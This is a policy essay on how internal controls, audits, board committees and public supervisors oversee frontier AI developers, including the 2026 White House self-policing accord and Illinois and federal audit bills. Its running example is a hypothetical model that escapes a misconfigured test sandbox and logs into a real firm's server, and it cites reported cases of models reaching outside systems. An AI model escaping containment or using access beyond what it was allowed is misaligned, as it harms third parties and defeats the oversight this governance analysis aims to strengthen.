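# Internal controls, external audits and board responsibility as safeguards for AI, and the limits of thin government supervision

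## Controls, audits, boards and supervisors: what each does

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have engineers who test the models and put technical barriers around them to prevent dangerous failures. Internal auditors can check that the barriers work, outside auditors can check again, and the board of directors can insist on hearing what the auditors find. In banking, aviation and nuclear power, a government regulator also supervises companies and has the legal power to demand information and order changes. AI developers in the United States face little such supervision, and people who work on AI policy disagree about whether a company's own controls, outside audits and an accountable board could replace it.

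On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee, and that the pact created no new regulatory requirements.

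### One finding, from the alarm to the regulator

Suppose a developer tests how well an unreleased model can break into computers. The test is meant to run in a sandbox, a closed network with made-up targets, but somebody has set the network up wrongly, and the model gets out to the internet and logs in to a real firm's server. This example is hypothetical, but Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which models reached real systems or got beyond the test environment.

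For AI safety, it is more useful to define an internal control narrowly, as a rule, test or technical barrier that a company uses to prevent, detect or correct a problem in its own work. Suppose an alarm alerts an engineer to traffic leaving a sandbox. The sandbox is a control that should have prevented the problem, the alarm is a control that detected it, and shutting down the run is the start of correcting it. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets standards for that profession, uses a broader definition that covers any action management, the board or others take to manage risk and make the organisation more likely to meet its goals.

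The engineer works for the company, quite possibly under the manager who wants the test finished. The engineer will see more than anyone at a later stage of oversight, because they can check the network logs and the full record of what the model did, and ask the colleague who built the sandbox. But they have little authority. They can stop the run, but probably can't postpone the model's release or contact the firm whose server the model entered.

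The engineer's report goes to the risk team, whose members are also company employees and answer to an executive. They know less than the engineer about this event but more about its context, such as whether other groups copied the same network settings or whether an odd log entry last month came from the same fault. Their powers depend on company policy, which might let the head of risk hold back a release, though the chief executive who granted that power can usually withdraw it.

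Internal auditors ask why the sandbox passed its safety check, how many earlier tests ran on the same settings, and whether anyone made the repair that management reported last week. The company pays them, but under the IIA's guidance the board hires and fires their chief, meets that person without management present, and ensures that the team has free access to people and data. Internal auditors can therefore insist on documents and answers. They are deliberately given no power to order the repair, because an auditor who redesigns the sandbox can no longer assess it impartially.

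The external auditor works for a separate organisation, often one that the developer pays. A contract or a law determines what the auditor can see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, with the most sensitive material open only to a few auditors, on site, under strict confidentiality terms. Even with this access, the auditor has no authority over the company and can only refuse to sign a favourable conclusion, or resign. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) makes the general point that audits only produce information, which somebody else has to use to secure accountability.

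Inside the company, that somebody is the board or one of its committees. The directors learn about the sandbox indirectly, from management's summary and the two auditors' reports. But their power is nearly complete. They can stop the tests, hold the release, pay for a better sandbox or replace the chief executive. In most companies, though, the directors answer mainly to the owners, and the firm whose server the model entered has no vote.

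A public supervisor, where there is one, is paid by the government and sees whatever the law allows it to demand. It can order the repair, forbid further tests until the company makes it, and impose penalties. Unlike anyone in the company, it can also require every other developer to check for the same hole.

Some public bodies examine models without being supervisors in this sense. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models. A proposed federal framework would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a deadline would let developers ship if the evaluation ran late. Officials with only those powers might well learn that a model can escape a sandbox, but they could do little more about it than the external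 auditor.

People with more authority mostly know less about the event, so much depends on whether those below them pass on what they know. If the engineer dismisses the alarm as a glitch, the directors may never hear of it. This is one reason the IIA insists that the roles operate at the same time rather than in sequence. An internal auditor who inspects a sample of sandboxes every month can find a problem even if no alarm goes off.

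### The Three Lines Model

The company's part of this chain follows the Three Lines Model, which the IIA issued in 2013 as the Three Lines of Defense and renamed in 2020. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a further revision, written mainly for boards, came out on 8 July 2026. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the core structure did not change.

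Management makes up the first two lines. The first line is the people who do the company's work and manage the risks that come with it. At an AI developer, these are the researchers and engineers who train, test and release models, and their managers. The second line is specialist risk and compliance staff, who provide expertise to the first line, monitor it and challenge it. Internal audit is the third line. The board, which is not one of the three lines, delegates the work to management, receives assurance from internal audit about how management is doing, and remains accountable for the whole. External auditors provide additional assurance when a law or regulator expects it, or when the board or management asks for it.

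The most important division is between the second line and the third. Second-line staff may have a direct route to the board, and the law often requires one in regulated financial institutions, but in the IIA's words they are "never fully independent from management". When a risk team approves the sandbox, management is therefore approving its own work. That approval is not an independent check, though it may be expert and honest, and may well be the best-informed opinion available.

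Teams do not always fit neatly into one line. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, complains that the 2026 wording is so broad that it no longer settles who belongs in the second line. His example is information security, whose staff both run controls and advise others on them. AI safety teams can have the same double role. A team that designs a sandbox and then reviews it is doing first-line work on that sandbox, whatever the team is called. Marks also recalls that IIA leaders described the 2013 version to him as a way of explaining where internal audit fits, not as a framework for companies to adopt, which is a reason to expect less of it. The Three Lines Model assigns roles but sets no standard for how secure a sandbox has to be, and a company can fill every role with people who know too little about AI to ask the right question.

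### Testing a model, verifying a claim, auditing an organisation

People use "audit" loosely for three different activities, and the sandbox case separates them.

Testing a model means giving it tasks and studying what it does. A tester could establish that this model can find and exploit a gap in a network. Verifying a claim means checking a particular statement by the company against evidence. If the developer has announced that its hacking tests never have internet access, a verifier would check the network settings and logs and find the statement false. Auditing an organisation means judging whether the company's systems and practices as a whole meet some standard. An auditor would ask who approves a sandbox, what happens when an alarm goes off at night, and whether a manager can approve a test without proper review to meet a launch date.

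An excellent test of the model could miss the sandbox problem entirely, because part of the fault lay in a network and in whoever failed to check it. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor examines one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. They add that a model the company has never released can cause harm, as in this case. Their definition of frontier AI auditing includes both verifying safety and security claims and evaluating systems and practices, and it requires deep access to non-public information for both.

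Verification can show that a developer's claim is true without showing that the practice it describes is adequate. If a developer truthfully stated that it inspects every sandbox once a quarter, a verifier would confirm it, but deciding whether that is often enough requires a standard. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits need a meaningful set of standards, with strong incentives to comply, before they can do much good.

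Audits of models and audits of governance also use different methods. Diakopoulos describes model audits as typically comparing inputs with outputs, which requires at least the ability to query the model. Access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, helps with harder questions, such as whether further training would remove its safeguards. Governance audits rely on interviews and case studies to work out who knew what, and when. Diakopoulos would not call a product team's check of its own product an "audit", and suggests "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise instead. "Evaluation" is the better choice, since "assurance" has a separate technical meaning.

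### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors use "assurance" to mean a statement that raises other people's confidence in something, made after comparing it with established criteria. The word also means the degree of confidence that the evidence justifies, which the profession grades as limited or reasonable. The IIA ties the difference to the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures.

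For limited assurance on the sandboxes, an auditor might read the testing policy, interview the head of testing and look through a few records. The conclusion is usually worded negatively, stating that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the controls were failing. Reasonable assurance requires much more work. The auditor might choose the sandboxes without the company's help, try to reach the internet from inside each one, and check whether past alarms led to repairs. That work can support a positive opinion that the controls operated effectively. Reasonable assurance is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, because the auditor has examined only a sample.

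Both auditors could be honest and competent, and a press release could call either engagement an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues propose graded AI Assurance Levels partly to stop readers from confusing the two. They also warn that AI systems change so fast that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. An opinion on last month's sandboxes may have little bearing on the ones in use now.

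### From self-regulation to direct supervision

Governments can leave all of this machinery to the companies or take over a part of it. Four arrangements mark out the range.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who checks | If the company leaves the sandbox unrepaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | The company or its industry | The company, or an auditor it chooses | The board may act; outsiders can object if they find out |
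| Audit required by law | Legislators, or a standards body they rely on | A private auditor | The auditor reports the failure; the law determines what follows |
| Regulation of the firm's management system | The law demands a safety process; the company designs it | The company, with officials reviewing the process | Officials can penalise the company for not following its own process |
| Direct supervision | Legislators and officials | Officials, continuously | Officials can order the repair and stop the tests |

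Self-regulation can include every safeguard in the Three Lines Model and an outside auditor, but the company may drop any of them without breaking a law. The accord is a form of self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

A law that requires a company to undergo an audit does not by itself require the company to do well in it. Such laws could differ greatly. One might require only that the auditor's report exist, another that the company publish it, and another that the company correct whatever the auditor finds.

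Regulating the management system reaches further into the company but leaves the technical choices there. An official would check whether the developer has a procedure for isolating tests and whether staff followed it, so a developer can pass by following a poor procedure. Under direct supervision, the official can ask about a particular sandbox and order a change to it, but this requires officials who understand sandboxes. Actual regimes often combine these arrangements, and a supervisor may rely heavily on legally required audits.

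### Two meanings of "substitute"

Calling company safeguards a substitute for a regulator can mean either that they do the same job or that they make the regulator less necessary. Good locks are a substitute for detectives only in the second sense, since they can't investigate a burglary but may reduce the number of detectives a town needs.

In the first sense, the answer in the sandbox case is mixed. A board can order the repair as firmly as any supervisor, and probably sooner. But if the board prefers not to act, nobody below it can force it to, and a board cannot send inspectors to a competitor. An external auditor who works for several developers might notice a fault they share, though confidentiality terms could prevent the auditor from giving a warning.

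The second sense concerns amounts, and only evidence can settle it. If controls catch most faults and boards make sure they are fixed, a supervisor has less to find and might manage with fewer staff for each company. Brundage and colleagues reject the first sense, writing that auditing complements regulation and does not replace it. But they also recommend private auditors to avoid depending entirely on governments for technical expertise and capacity, which is a version of the second sense. Internal audit can also reduce supervisors' work because, as the Chartered IIA's *The three lines of defence* notes, it can assure regulators that a firm's controls are working.

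Company safeguards may work well partly because a government supervisor could check on them. Managers may respond promptly to an engineer's warning, and directors may read the audit report, because an official could soon ask what they did. A good record at closely supervised companies is therefore weak evidence of how the same safeguards would perform without supervision.

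## The case for letting companies police themselves

The White House accord is the clearest statement so far of the view that AI companies can supervise themselves. It has one page of text and one of signatures, and is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump published it on his social media site as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Researchers normally reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but here it refers to AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" in official use (White House, 2026, *Fact Sheet*).

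Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. More than a dozen AI and technology chief executives attended the White House meeting (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*), so most of them did not sign.

### The four layers

The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It then calls for companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists.

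The first layer is internal controls. During training and after release, companies are to monitor what their models can do, and how well the models' behaviour matches what the developers want, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Most of this layer commits companies only to monitoring, and the accord does not specify how dangerous a capability has to be before a company must act. The accord is stricter on hacking, where companies are to ensure that their models do not break into or access technical systems in unintended ways. A developer whose model escaped from a sandbox into a real firm's server would have broken that commitment, however good its monitoring was.

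The next safeguard is an internal team with the authority to ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems. It isn't clear whether this means internal audit in the IIA's sense, because a team responsible for getting problems fixed sounds more like a risk or compliance department. A company could probably satisfy the wording with such a department, which would leave the board without an internal check independent of management.

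The third layer is an "independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a favourable report would not show that the controls are adequate. The accord also does not specify how much the auditor may see or whether the work should support limited or reasonable assurance.

Finally, each company is to designate an independent committee of its board of directors. The committee receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. This is arguably the most valuable of the four promises, because directors have the power to act on problems and would no longer have to rely solely on a chief executive who might not want to raise them.

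The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models become more capable. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no deadlines, so a company that plans to hire its first external auditor in 2028 has not broken it. It sets no penalties either, although House Speaker Mike Johnson, previewing the pact that afternoon, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description because no court or agency has the job of enforcing it. A company that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord might face claims that it had misled customers or investors, but those claims would rest on general law, and someone outside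 the company would first have to discover the deception.

Finding out would be hard because the signatories did not promise to publish anything. The accord says the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, yet it requires the auditor to report only to the board committee. It also does not define an auditor, and it sets no qualifications, no limit on fees or other business with the company, and no test of independence.

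The accord also gives nobody a new power to stop a release. Directors already have that power, but the accord does not specify when they should use it. An external auditor could report in March that a model's safeguards had failed, the committee could order a repair, and the company could still comply with the accord if it released the model in April with the repair half finished.

Defenders of the accord can reasonably answer that a one-page statement of principles need not contain an audit manual, and that the companies can work out the details at their regular meetings. Londono (2026) takes roughly this view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono describes the document as a path toward a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, while adding that other questions about governing frontier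 AI remain unanswered. But the details would determine how demanding the accord is, and the companies that have to meet the standards will write them.

### Trump's committee of ten

Trump also told reporters that a committee of about ten people, separate from the four layers, would "watch over the whole enterprise". He said he would name someone to oversee the agreement within days, after consulting the industry (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

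The effect of the presidential appointees would depend on their powers. If they could demand documents and order changes, they would in effect be a small government supervisor, and the arrangement would no longer be self-regulation. Giving them those powers would probably take an act of Congress. If they could only ask questions, they would learn only what the companies chose to tell them. They might still be useful, since a chief executive may find it awkward to refuse a request from a presidential appointee. Consulting the industry about the appointments is a sensible way to find people who understand the technology, but it can easily produce overseers whom the industry likes.

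### Judging whether the companies carry it out

As Rugaber and colleagues noted, the companies had already adopted some of the accord's measures in some form or had promised to. This makes it hard to credit the accord with what the signatories do next. OpenAI, for example, halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". If OpenAI had halted the rollout a week later, the decision would have looked like a result of the accord.

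The six companies also have different amounts of work to do. Google belongs to Alphabet and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the relevant directors sit on parent-company boards that have much else to oversee, and the accord does not specify whose board should form the committee. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, so promises about training and deploying frontier models cover only a small part of its business. At Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, the recent testing incidents would be an obvious place for auditors to start.

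A few facts would show whether a signatory had carried out the accord: the names of its auditor and committee members, the date and scope of its first assessment, and what it changed as a result. The accord does not require companies to release these facts, so a signatory that did all of this quietly would get no credit and would look much the same from outside as one that did very little.

### What its supporters say

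Trump told Semafor that "there should be tremendous self-regulation", and later that day he said that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". He compared the accord to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks earlier, though, he had called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that would address the risks and keep the United States ahead of China, according to *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (IANS, 2026). In the same remarks, he asked why the leading AI companies wanted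 the government to regulate them.

According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg, speaking for the companies, said they had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. He also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang made the commercial point more directly, saying that "safety is how trust is earned."

None of them set out a complete argument. Put together and made as strong as possible, it would run roughly like this:

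1. Developers know more about their own models than anyone in government does.
2. Technical methods change faster than officials can write rules.
3. Reputation and legal liability give developers enough reason to be careful.
4. A regulator would probably be slow, captured by the industry, or protective of the biggest companies.
5. Holding back American developers would do more harm than the accidents a regulator might prevent.

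Therefore, companies should police themselves. The claims about knowledge, speed, incentives and regulators are empirical, so evidence could in principle disprove any of them. The claim about harm is partly empirical and partly a judgement about how to weigh lost growth, or a lost race with China, against accidents.

### Knowledge and speed

The claim that developers know more than officials is the best supported. The engineer who built a sandbox knows things about it that an official would need weeks to learn. This is a good reason for companies to design and run their own controls, and hardly anyone proposes that officials do it for them. It is a weaker reason for keeping officials out, because the accord itself calls for an outsider to judge whether the controls work. If an auditor can learn enough to do that, so can an official with the same access and training. A defender of self-regulation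 would have to add that governments can't hire such people or would misuse what they learned. Either could be true, but neither follows from developers knowing more.

Speed matters because a rule that specifies a particular test or technical barrier may be out of date before it takes effect, while a company can change an internal policy in an afternoon. But this argument applies mainly to detailed technical rules. A law that requires companies to isolate dangerous tests but lets them choose the method would go out of date much more slowly. The six rival companies may also be slow to agree, and the accord sets no timetable for their meetings.

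The events of 2026 also count against the idea that government is too slow to matter. In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. By June, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, the administration had applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which forced the company to withdraw both from public access. Supporters of self-regulation could still take the episode as a warning, because an improvised ban is a crude tool and the think tank calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The episode suggests that officials without a settled procedure may do nothing for a while and then do something drastic.

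### Reputation and liability

The case for self-policing depends most on the argument from incentives, because developers' superior knowledge would not be reassuring if they had little reason to be careful.

There is some evidence that companies can police themselves. Three of the signatories disclosed embarrassing incidents, and OpenAI abandoned a launch over safety concerns. Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company that hopes to sell its models to banks and hospitals has good reason to avoid a reputation for failing to control them.

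But a company has reason to prevent only the losses it expects to bear. Suppose a better sandbox costs $2 million and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point. Suppose also that the accident would do $1 billion of damage, mostly to other people, and that the developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers. These figures are invented. The sandbox is worth $10 million to society, which is one per cent of $1 billion, but only $1 million to the developer. A perfectly rational developer would not buy it. More generally, a company will take a precaution when

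cost < (reduction in the chance of an accident) × (the company's own loss),

while society would want it whenever the cost is less than the same reduction multiplied by everyone's loss. Self-policing works well when the two losses are close. They are furthest apart for the worst accidents, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, which Basu describes, laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No court could make a company pay for a catastrophe of that kind.

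Courts could narrow the gap for smaller accidents by making developers pay for more of the damage. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risks requires "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". Pascal was referring to the competition that pushes developers into unsafe decisions whose harms fall on the public. Competition also makes the sandbox look like a worse investment, because a developer that uses it might lose customers to a rival that launches first.

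Another weakness of relying on reputation is that it penalizes companies only for the failures people hear about. A developer that discloses an incident gets bad publicity that it may have avoided by keeping quiet. Companies deserve credit for voluntary disclosures, but outsiders cannot tell what share of incidents they disclose.

### Regulators and incumbents

Regulators do sometimes come to serve the companies they oversee, which economists call capture. They can also protect established companies by imposing costs that a company with thousands of employees will barely notice but a start-up can't afford. This history lends weight to Vance's question about why the leading developers want regulation.

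A developer might also ask for regulation because it sincerely wants to spend more time on safety but fears that its rivals would pull ahead if it did so alone. A rule that binds everyone removes that fear. The request fits both this explanation and the more suspicious one, so it is poor evidence for either. The specific rules a company asks for could be better evidence. A developer that seeks obligations scaled to the power of its models is probably not trying to shut out small competitors, but one that seeks an expensive licence for everybody might be.

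Voluntary arrangements can favour incumbents too. In early August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it would treat frontier models. The administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for the most capable models but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI labs were unhappy. Two months later six large companies agreed to meet and write safety standards together. If customers or Congress later adopt those standards, smaller developers will have to follow rules that their biggest competitors wrote. A regulator would at least normally have to publish a draft and take comments.

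The risk of regulatory capture is real, but it does not clearly favour self-regulation. The accord's supporters would have to show that regulators' faults are worse than those of companies overseeing themselves, and they have offered little evidence on that comparison.

### The race with China

Trump's own argument was based less on the failings of regulators than on the harm restraint would do. He promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, which he described as a contest between the United States and China with a winner, a loser and no second place. Someone who believes this will accept a fairly high risk of accidents.

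Yet in the same speech Trump said that the United States was "leading by a lot". A country with a large lead risks less by spending a few weeks on checks before each release than one that is level or behind. Supervision may also take less time than its opponents expect, and accidents cause delays too, as OpenAI's halted rollout showed. Amodei appeared to reject the choice between speed and safety when he told the meeting that "we can win safely".

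### First replies

Amodei signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". He said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Sacks supported the one-page accord because he thought it showed that the companies had taken responsibility, while Amodei saw it as the beginning of something that the signatories had not yet agreed on.

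Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation for the major developers. Outside experts disagreed about whether that was wise. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, and pointed out that innovation includes better ways of making models safe. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing". Jia cited recent hacking incidents and warned that as models improve, "the consequences of such things are only going to get greater".

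Those incidents prompted the most pointed complaint, that Washington had responded to a run of safety failures by formalising the system under which they happened. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, someone inside the company knew enough to warn executives, who did not act.

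A supporter of the accord could reply that a board committee with its own line to the safety team should prevent exactly this failure, and that nobody has yet tried all four layers together. This is partly persuasive, but the companies already had some of these measures when the incidents occurred, and the accord adds no outside authority that could make an unwilling board act.

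## The case for independent auditors working under public rules

One option between a voluntary pact and a government inspectorate is a system in which the law requires audits, public officials decide who may carry them out, and private organisations do the detailed checking. A developer could not drop its auditor when the findings became awkward, and the auditor would answer to somebody besides the developer's board. Officials would have to know enough to judge auditors, but supporters expect this to be easier than judging every model and sandbox directly.

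The idea has broad support. Thirteen days before the accord, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others told Senate leaders in a letter that audits must be "both mandatory and conducted independently". They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set safety standards. OpenAI, which signed the voluntary accord, has also backed compulsory audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. One reason may be that a law would also bind its rivals.

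### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed an ambitious version of this idea in 2019, called "regulatory markets". The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a limit on a certain kind of accident. Private organisations apply for licences to act as regulators, and each develops its own rules and tests for achieving that outcome. Every company in the industry must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any private regulator whose clients fall short.

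Competition among private regulators is supposed to improve their methods, since one that found a cheaper way to detect faulty sandboxes would win clients. But it might win them even faster by overlooking the faults. The threat of losing its licence should discourage that, but only if officials can measure the outcome. They can do this for food poisoning, which happens often enough to show up in a bad inspector's record. AI catastrophes would be rare, so a careless regulator could keep a perfect record for years.

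Brundage and colleagues propose a narrower role for auditors, who would apply a company's own policies, the applicable regulations and industry best practice, but would not write the rules. An "auditor of auditors" would oversee them. It would be a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

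This body could judge an audit without waiting for an accident. For example, it could repeat some of the tests from a recent sandbox audit to see whether the auditor had missed anything. But it would need an agreed standard for what a good audit contains, which the field doesn't have yet.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from AAL-1 to AAL-4, with the auditor taking less on trust at each higher level.

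At AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Still, Brundage and colleagues call it the peak of current practice, since most outside assessments use only public information and publicly available products. In the sandbox case, an AAL-1 auditor might test the model thoroughly but would probably have to accept the company's description of the network around it.

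At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. The auditor might now read the network logs, interview the engineer who saw the alarm and find out who approved the settings.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume even less and cover all the relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4 the auditor can rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusion, which nobody can do yet. An auditor would have to know, for example, that the logs were complete and that the company was not running an undeclared model in another data centre. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend research and pilot projects for these two levels rather than a requirement.

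For now they recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the front. Neither level would reliably expose a company determined to lie. But a badly configured network is usually a mistake rather than a deception, and an AAL-2 auditor would have a fair chance of finding it.

The length of an auditor's involvement matters as much as the depth of the review, and a yearly audit alone would fall well short of the proposal. It combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change overnight, such as a model's configuration. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically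 when one of them stopped being true.

### What the laws and bills require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the first state laws on frontier AI safety, rely mainly on disclosure. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), such laws usually require transparency reports, risk assessments, governance frameworks and incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies ways to verify their claims. The report adds that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, so the state's means of verifying companies' claims are less developed than its reliance on them.

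Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law closely follows the Californian and New York template but adds an audit requirement, which has "no analog" in either state's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft in June. On 23 July they introduced part of it in the U.S. House as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and a referral to two committees. AI bills have generally moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills House committees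 approved over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September.

All these measures define a frontier model in much the same way, and the Illinois and federal texts set the threshold at more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training. The measures differ considerably on audits.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
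| Status | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Laws | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Bill, introduced July 2026 |
| Who undergoes an audit | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | No audit required | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers; the very largest also need a broader assessment |
| Who does it | A competent third party; no licence needed | – | A verifier with a federal licence | A competent third party for the audit; a licensed verifier for the assessment |
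| How often | Yearly | – | Twice a year | Audit yearly; assessment at least every six months |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | – | CAISI, and state attorneys general who opt in | The public, with redactions; federal officials can see the full assessment |
| What follows a bad one | The attorney general can sue a developer that broke its own safety plan | – | The developer must report its response; urgent dangers go to attorneys general | The developer must report its response; urgent dangers go to the Commerce Secretary, who can suspend the model |

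The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as large if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Because the Act counts spending, it covers a laboratory that has spent heavily on training but sold little, which the Illinois revenue test would miss.

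### Checking the plan or judging it

The Illinois audit mostly checks whether a company follows its own plan. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed the first chamber, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risks. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these duties, explains any material deviation and assesses the internal controls. A developer that promises quarterly sandbox inspections and carries them out therefore passes, even if the auditor thinks they should be weekly.

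The Illinois rules improve on the accord, whose auditor also checks whether controls are "operating as intended". In Illinois, the company must publish its intentions, cannot cancel the audit, and risks a penalty as high as $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that. But the company still chooses most of what the auditor measures.

The federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Licensed verifiers would also judge whether a very large developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. Each licence applicant would submit its own plan of tests and methods for the Under Secretary to approve, so two verifiers could work quite differently. This is close to what Hadfield and Clark proposed, although the licence depends on a verifier's methods as well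 as on results.

"Adequate" safeguards, in the unusual sense used here, must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits, with a 2% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $20 billion, so on a plain reading the model passes easily. Many people would still reject that risk, especially if the benefits went to someone else.

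The test also compares totals, so a developer could pass without taking every worthwhile precaution. A $2 million sandbox that prevented $10 million of expected damage would be worth it for society, but a developer whose model had $100 billion of benefits could leave it out and still pass. The Under Secretary also sets minimum requirements for the assessments, so regulations could require more. Without those requirements, the auditor would have to forecast a model's benefits as well as its dangers, and knowing how to test a network is little help in making those forecasts.

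### After a bad report

Suppose a licensed verifier reports on 1 March that a very large developer's sandboxes are unsafe. Under the FRONTIER Act the report goes to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so management can't delay or suppress it. By 15 March the developer must tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send the Under Secretary the opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

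If the opinion is that the repair won't work, the bill does not automatically require a better one. It lists penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, missing a report or misleading officials, but not for refusing a recommended repair. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and regulations could specify when corrective action becomes compulsory. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A model that had logged in to one firm's server would probably not qualify.

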